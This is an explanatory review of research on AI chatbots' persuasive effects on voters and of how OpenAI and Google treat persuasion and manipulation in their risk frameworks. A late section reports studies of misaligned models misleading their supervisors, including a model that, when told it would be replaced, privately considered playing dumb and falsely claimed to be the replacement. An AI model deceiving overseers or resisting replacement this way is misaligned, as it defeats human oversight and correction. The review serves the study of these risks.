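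Nobody in these experiments talked to both candidates' chatbots, but the differences between elections suggest that chatbots may persuade people less when they have already heard a lot of argument. The effects were smallest in the American presidential race, where most voters had heard years of argument about at least one of the candidates. They were much larger in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs, which most people had probably thought less about. Among 193 people without an extreme opinion, those who talked to a chatbot in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against. Among strong opponents, the chatbot in favour raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control conversation.

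If competing information explains this pattern, chatbots should have their largest effects in local elections, on obscure ballot questions and on new issues, where a voter may hear only one side in any detail. But the experiments also differed in their chatbots and participants, so the pattern could have other causes. A better test would randomly assign people to hear from one side or both, then ask for their opinion again a few weeks later.

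### Whether people trust the chatbot

Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which does not match this description of the American experiment. A campaign could not honestly introduce its chatbot as neutral, and the chatbot's effect might be smaller if voters knew that a campaign was running it.

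In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (PNAS Nexus), DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much a model's persuasiveness depends on appearing neutral. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each believed something about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the other party. The strongest version of this warning also described the possible political sympathies of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

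Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less (16% to 40%). The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, so a reputation for bias could reduce the number of people who use a chatbot as well as its effect on those who do.

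The 28% may be an underestimate. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people because they had agreed with a misconception, and people chosen for a high answer tend to give a somewhat lower one the next time, even if nothing persuades them. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so it can't separate this drift from persuasion. If drift accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, for example, the warning would have removed about 38% of the real effect. Most of the effect would remain, at least when the chatbot defends a position that experts share.

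The evidence is more mixed on whether people resist a chatbot because it is a machine. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived*, had a chatbot argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, such as a journalist, but gave the chatbot the same instructions in both cases. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points out of 100 with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human label.

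This difference of 5.9 points depends partly on who was left in the analysis. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those given the human label, judging by the published statistics. People who found the conversation unconvincing may have been more likely to become suspicious, and the researchers did not exclude anyone from the AI group for similar reasons. If the 87 were included and had not changed their minds at all, the human label's advantage would shrink to roughly 1.4 points. The excluded participants had believed the theory about as firmly as the others beforehand, but this does not show how they responded to the conversation.

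An earlier, similarly designed experiment on conspiracy theories in general found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have grown warier of AI since then, or may care more about the source when the subject is their health. Requiring campaign chatbots to identify themselves might make them somewhat less persuasive, but in both experiments the chatbot changed beliefs even when people knew it was an AI.

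### From an opinion to a vote

People can shift on a 100-point scale without changing their votes. In the published peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a reviewer noted that a move from 100 to 98 is inconsequential and asked how many people had crossed the middle. The table above largely resolves this question, because stated votes changed by about as many percentage points as preferences changed by scale points. The average shift therefore did not come only from small changes among committed voters.

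In the persuasion contest, 48% of people who initially opposed their assigned policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different kinds of human persuader. Some of them would probably have switched sides after a neutral conversation too, especially those who started near the middle.

Turnout is harder to change because about half the participants in the American and Canadian experiments were already certain or nearly certain that they would vote. In the United States, a chatbot that favoured the participant's own candidate raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points more than one that favoured the opponent. Among participants who were not already certain, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. The equivalent effects in Canada were not significant.

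All these outcomes are statements about what people intend to do. Another reviewer of the paper by Lin and colleagues noted that the study had not assessed real behaviour, such as turnout or donations, and that inferring a meaningful influence on elections from a shift of 2 or 3 points could be an overreach. Researchers could at least check the effect on turnout in the United States, where public records show who voted, though not for whom.

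A change in opinion may not lead to a matching change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated. Information-dense conversations, which change opinions most, were less effective at getting people to act. The same team's donation experiment shows that AI can change behaviour immediately after a conversation, but donating part of a small bonus takes much less effort than voting.

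### Chatbots outside the survey

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. In an unpublished draft, they reported that these comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

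The researchers had not asked the users or the moderators for permission. Some of their accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. When the researchers disclosed the experiment in April 2025, the moderators complained that it had manipulated people without consent, and Reddit said it would take legal action. The researchers decided not to publish.

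The result would be hard to interpret even without the ethical problems. The forum's users had invited strangers to change their minds, which most voters never do. The AI and human comments were not randomly assigned to the same posts. An invented life story can persuade by itself, so the delta count may reflect lies about the speaker as much as the quality of the arguments. The experiment does show that AI comments could go unnoticed for months in a forum devoted to argument, and that some users found them convincing without being paid to read them.

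Direct evidence from campaigns is still limited. In December 2025, AISI reported little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election published by Convos. But a campaign's use of AI does not show how well it persuades voters. A campaign could measure this cheaply by having its chatbot text a random half of the voters on its list and polling both halves later.

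### Multiplying the steps

A simple calculation shows which of these uncertainties matters most. Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot in an electorate of one million voters:

votes gained = voters × share who have the conversation × votes gained per conversation × share of the effect left on polling day

Assume that 2% of voters have a full conversation, that it wins 5 votes per 100 people, as the pro-Carney chatbot did in Canada, and that half the effect survives until the election:

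1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 500 votes

Those 500 people are 0.05% of the electorate. If they would all otherwise have voted for the main opponent, the margin between the two candidates changes by 1,000 votes. The next table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Votes gained, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who have the conversation | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 25 to 5,000 |
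| Votes gained per 100 conversations | 1.4 | 5 | 7.2 | 140 to 720 |
| Share of the effect left | 14% | 50% | 100% | 140 to 1,000 |

The values for votes gained per conversation come from the American and Canadian experiments. The lowest value for persistence is the AI's result after up to ten months, and the highest assumes a conversation on polling day. The low and middle values for exposure are guesses. The high value is roughly the share of Americans who told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

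Exposure changes the result by a factor of 200, persistence by a factor of 7 and persuasiveness by a factor of 5. Even if the lowest plausible exposure were 1% instead of 0.1%, exposure would still matter more than either of the other two. The campaign gains 2 votes with all three assumptions at their lowest and 14,400 with all three at their highest. The higher figure is 1.4% of the electorate, which would decide a close race.

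The calculation assumes that people who would talk to a campaign's chatbot are like the participants in the experiments. If most of the chatbot's users already support the candidate, the campaign will gain fewer votes from each conversation. The calculation also leaves out the opponent's chatbot, which could cancel much of the gain.

In an election, an AI system's capacity to hold many conversations may matter more than its persuasive advantage over champion debaters. The AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters, but a campaign would gain more from doubling the number of conversations than from that advantage. A human team can do this only by hiring more people, whereas an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once if enough voters are willing to talk.

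### One conversation or many

Several of these steps suggest that survey effects overstate real influence. But someone who uses the same assistant every day could discuss politics with it dozens of times a year, so an experiment with one conversation might also understate the assistant's influence.

The total effect of repeated conversations depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose that every conversation is as persuasive as the first and that opinions fade steadily, with 40% of an effect left after a month. With one conversation a month, the total effect just after each conversation would eventually reach 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of the first. With one a week, about 81% would be left each time, and the total would eventually reach roughly five times the first effect. These assumptions favor the persuader, because later conversations will probably repeat some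 of the same arguments, and people who have already changed their minds can't be persuaded much further.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested repeated exposure more directly in their 2026 preprint. For eight weeks, some participants used a covertly persuasive chatbot as they would an ordinary one, and it had little effect on their political views. This is evidence against persuasive effects building up strongly over time, although people who mainly want help with everyday tasks probably give a chatbot fewer chances to argue about politics than participants in a persuasion experiment do.

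## How the findings entered AI risk assessments

AI companies test new models before release for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Since 2023, companies and governments have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among these abilities. OpenAI included it, removed it and then partly restored it, while Google added it in 2025. Their reasons mostly concern the kind of harm persuasion could do and depend little on how many points a model shifts opinion in an experiment.

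### What the International AI Safety Report took from the experiments

The experiments matter more in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks that independent experts published in February 2026. It concludes that AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as non-experts, but that evidence of their effect outside the laboratory is limited.

The assessment gives the effect of AI messages as 9 percentage points in the PNAS experiment on model size and 12 in the *Science* study, but the averages were 5.8 and 9.4. The higher figures appear to describe the most persuasive models. They suit a risk assessment, which has to consider what the best model can do, but readers could mistake them for typical results.

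The review also cites the *Science* study's estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points with every tenfold increase in computing power. That estimate comes from open models with identical post-training. Size hardly predicted persuasiveness among models post-trained by their developers, the kind most people use, so the estimate is a poor guide to how persuasive a company's next product will be.

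The review describes the evidence on personalization as mixed. It cites Argyle and colleagues and the *Science* study for small or null effects, and Matz and colleagues, among others, for gains of about 3 percentage points. But Matz and colleagues mostly asked people to rate messages or say what they would pay, so their gains are not changes of opinion. AISI, by contrast, reports that personalization consistently added less than one point in its own experiments, and identifies post-training and prompting as the strongest influences on persuasion. AISI says it does this research to find out where the real risks lie without relying on speculation.

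Both conclusions about personalization would stand without the debate experiment. The September 2026 correction matters more for people who cite that experiment as proof that personal data make a model more persuasive. The 2026 paper on successive training stages, for example, misreads the 81.2% advantage over human debaters as such proof. Salvi and colleagues did not change that figure, so anyone checking the citation against the corrected article would still find it. But the claim needed a comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data, which they did correct.

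### OpenAI drops persuasion and partly restores it

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing new models for dangerous abilities. It tracked four risks on a scale from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI had narrowed the framework to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. To be tracked, a risk must also be measurable and have a plausible route to such harm. Existing tools must not already be able to produce the same outcome at the same scale or cost, and the damage must be either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI stated that persuasion does not meet the criteria, but did not specify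 which it fails.

Severity is the most obvious obstacle, because changing an election result would not count as severe harm unless it led to deaths or enormous losses. Measurement is a smaller obstacle, since researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness in a few weeks with a randomized experiment. However, OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a shift on an opinion scale is a weak indicator of that. Whether the damage could be repaired is debatable. Most of the opinion change in the persuasion contest had faded when researchers followed up after five to ten months, but an election result would stand even if some voters later returned to their earlier views.

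OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on content provenance, which help people find out where content came from. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company added that it would address persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating misuse. Provenance records may help investigators trace a campaign but may do little to make its arguments less convincing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

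Shyam Krishna, who studies AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators, or as an issue for its own usage rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) strongly opposed the decision in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and he objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a subject for further research. He also thinks a company cannot protect itself by preparing only for attacks it can describe in detail, though he was writing mainly about models acting on their own.

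Some dangerous uses of persuasion stayed in the framework under other names. OpenAI's list of research subjects includes "long-range autonomy", which covers a model that deceives people to carry out an attack, and "undermining safeguards", which covers a model that deceives the people who are supposed to control it.

Persuasion became a concern again in 2026, this time a legal one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. Companies following this chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code is voluntary, as the experts who led the chapter's drafting note in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but it gives companies a way to comply with obligations under the EU's AI Act.

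On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it meets the European code and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out three capability tiers for every other listed risk, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the field is so new, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The lack of tiers is a little surprising because OpenAI had a graded scale for persuasion in 2023, though a model's persuasiveness is probably easier to grade than the harm someone could do with it.

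### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations. Google told Axios that it had developed new tests for this, some with human participants.

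The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) adds that the model must be likely to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. It does not specify how large a change in belief would be substantial. Google would release a model that reached this threshold only after an internal review had accepted the remaining risk. The review would rely partly on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

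Google recommends moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches its manipulation threshold. It advises against stricter measures because it expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. But it recommends the same level of protection for models that could help with a biological attack or a major cyberattack. Google describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory and may change it substantially.

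Google and OpenAI both think that much of the defence against manipulation must come from outside the model, and both now call their approach to it exploratory. But Google set a provisional threshold, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's 2026 document has no tiers for manipulation. Better estimates of persuasive effects would probably not make the two companies' policies more similar, because these arguments apply whether a model moves opinion by 5 points or by 15.

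### Publication lag

The companies could not have based their decisions about upcoming models on the journal experiments, because the results came too late.

| Experiment | Data from | Journal publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored messages (PNAS) | July 2023 | June 2024 | 11 months |
| Debates with GPT-4 (*Nature Human Behaviour*) | December 2023 to April 2024 | May 2025 | 13 months |
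| Model size (PNAS) | April to May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| Theories of persuasion (PNAS) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months |
| Nineteen models in conversation (*Science*) | December 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | 7 months |

The delay starts when data collection ends. Preprints shorten it considerably. The *Science* team released one in July 2025, two months after finishing its experiments, and the debate study had been available as a working paper since 2024. But preprints also spread errors sooner. The debate study's working paper already contained the P value that Salvi and colleagues later corrected.

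The journal published the debate study on 19 May 2025 and the correction on 3 September 2026. Between those dates, Google introduced its threshold, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, and OpenAI published its governance framework. By the time of the correction, GPT-4 was more than three years old, and researchers had tested much newer models against champion debaters.

The lag matters less for findings about people than for findings about models. For example, if the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone, that should still be true when a new model writes the argument. But a company can't learn from a journal article how persuasive its next model will be or how many false claims that model will make, so it has to test the model itself.

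### Capability, tendency and manipulation

In nearly all the journal experiments, researchers told a model which side to take and asked it to persuade people. The results therefore show how persuasive a model can be when instructed. Risk assessors also need to know whether it tends to persuade without instructions and whether its influence is manipulative. A model's persuasive ability doesn't settle either question. A model might be very persuasive on request but otherwise not volunteer opinions, while a much weaker persuader might constantly flatter its users into trusting it. The size of a persuasive effect also doesn't show whether the model was manipulative, because honest arguments can be very persuasive and lies can fail.

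The documents also define manipulation differently:

| Source | What counts as manipulation |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Influencing people without their full awareness or understanding |
| Google DeepMind's research | Exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Strategically distorting people's behaviour, for example to interfere in an election |

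Risk assessments could differ on whether the most persuasive conversations in the *Science* study, in which 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, count as manipulation. The participants knew that they were discussing a policy, and the chatbot mostly offered what looked like evidence, so it did not obviously exploit an emotional weakness. But the participants did not know which claims were false, and could hardly have fully understood how the chatbot was influencing them. Under OpenAI's definition, the answer might depend on whether the conversations were part of a campaign.

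*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers measured a model's tendency to manipulate as well as its capability. They ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants made decisions in simulated investment scenarios, and others stated their preferences among dietary supplements. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model without such instructions, or a comparison condition without AI. They measured changes in beliefs and behaviour and counted the manipulative tactics in the transcripts.

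The models used the most manipulative tactics when instructed to do so, which is some evidence that the count measures manipulation. How often they manipulated people without being instructed to matters more for risk assessment, but King does not give that figure. The diagram of the study calls that condition "non-explicit steering", so the model may still have had a goal for the participant. If so, the results would show how often a model with such a goal uses manipulation, not how often an ordinary assistant does.

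The models were least successful on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. An effect measured on immigration or the monarchy may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model could talk someone into a bad investment. King also reports that some tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harmful choices, but says this needs more research.

Models could learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly on user feedback, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may reward a model for misleading users or telling them what they want to hear. Experiments in which a researcher tells the model which side to argue cannot detect this tendency, because they don't show what the model would do without that instruction.

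### DeliberationBench

People who discuss politics with a language model may change their minds even when nobody has told the model to persuade them, and there is no agreed way to decide whether that is good or bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing these changes with those in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organizers survey the participants' opinions before and after. The idea is that people who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

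The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had instructions to act as a discussion partner, not a persuader. The rest talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

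About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages count movement in both directions, including any random variation between a person's two answers, so they cannot be compared with the persuasive effects in the earlier experiments.

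Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This association was significant for both the political proposals (P = 0.02) and those about chatbots (P = 0.01). It was not significant for either in the travel group, and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue caused the association. They may well be right, but the travel group had only a third as many people, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing.

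In the polls, deliberation also brought participants' opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, and the party gap was practically unchanged (+0.03, P = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' replies may have too readily supported what each person already thought, but they did not test this. The conversations may not have caused the wider spread, since the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (P = 0.07).

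The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of the qualities they were asked about. A company therefore can't assume that a model people find less compelling has less influence on them.

DeliberationBench shows that ordinary discussion with current models shifts opinions, in directions that need not cause alarm, but it provides weaker evidence about whether models manipulate people. A model can push people towards the same conclusion as a deliberative poll by unfair means. If deliberation had raised support for nuclear power, a chatbot that raised it by inventing statistics would also do well on the benchmark. The researchers accept that different processes can produce similar results, and advise developers not to train models to match the polls. They also point out that poll results depend on who chooses the briefing materials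 and go out of date, and that a well-informed model might sometimes improve on them.

### Persuading the people in charge of a model

So far, the persuader has been a tool for someone else, such as a campaign. Researchers also worry that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could persuade the people who supervise it. Such a model might only have to convince a few engineers that a failed safety test was a false alarm, which is a much smaller task than changing millions of votes.

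Opinion experiments are a poor guide to whether a model could mislead its supervisors, because supervisors are specialists who are supposed to be suspicious. An experiment by Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes, is a better guide. The 108 participants had 30 minutes to work through realistic scenarios with 40,000 words of documents, and could earn $30. They had too little time to read everything, much as supervisors would if they relied on a model to summarize its own work. A model that was trying to mislead them raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The experiment did not compare the model with a human who tried to mislead them.

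The same review reproduces a test in which Meinke and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 3 to protect its goal at all costs. After reading that the company planned to replace it, the model reasoned privately that it might be best to play dumb, then told its supposed managers that it was already the replacement. This shows that the model could attempt such a deception, but the extreme instruction makes the test weak evidence that a model would do so unprompted. The test also had no real supervisor who had to decide whether to believe the model.

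Companies increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so a misaligned model might have to persuade AI systems as well as people. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory included persuasion between models in their risk assessment. They report that recent reasoning models persuade much better than earlier ones, and that a training method designed to make models harder to persuade reduced their opinion shifts by up to 62%. Such tests are quick and need no human participants, but they can't replace experiments with people, who may find different arguments convincing.

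The company frameworks do not treat this scenario as persuasion. Google lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse by people, and has a separate threshold for models stealthy enough to evade basic oversight. OpenAI would probably treat it as an attempt to undermine safeguards. Either approach could work, provided the tests for stealth and sabotage include attempts to persuade a human supervisor.

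### Whether persuasion is a severe risk

Persuasion is treated as a severe risk partly because of the number of people who use AI. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A widely used assistant that slightly favoured one side would reach far more people than any campaign's chatbot. The review also predicts that models will gain influence as users become emotionally attached to them and as they start to act on people's behalf, for example by researching a target or buying presents. Persuasion can also lead to harms that companies already track, because the easiest way to break into a secure network is sometimes to persuade an employee to give access.

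The review also gives reasons why AI persuasion may be weaker outside experiments. Reaching people is costly, they encounter competing views, and they have more to lose from changing their minds in real life than in a survey. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that the content had spread widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media companies flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated. The 1% figure may be too low for written arguments, because it is hard to identify which ones are AI-generated. For example, the Zurich researchers' AI comments went unnoticed on Reddit for months.

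A further objection is that limits on persuasion would also prevent useful conversations. In one experiment in the review, talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. A developer can't remove a model's ability to persuade people of falsehoods without also weakening its ability to correct them. This is a good argument against making models less persuasive in general, but not against measuring how persuasive they are or what they do without instructions.

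Much of the disagreement is about what counts as severe harm. Present evidence gives little reason to rank persuasion with biological weapons if severe harm means thousands of deaths. But a broader definition could include a stolen election or a public that can no longer trust what it reads. Deaths and financial losses are the wrong measures of those harms, so under that definition OpenAI's criteria excluded the risk automatically.

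Monitoring after release, which OpenAI prefers, also works only if the company can see how people use its model. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, but a developer can't see what people do with an open model they download and run privately, so its last chance to measure the risk is before release. In the *Science* study, a small open model became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies.
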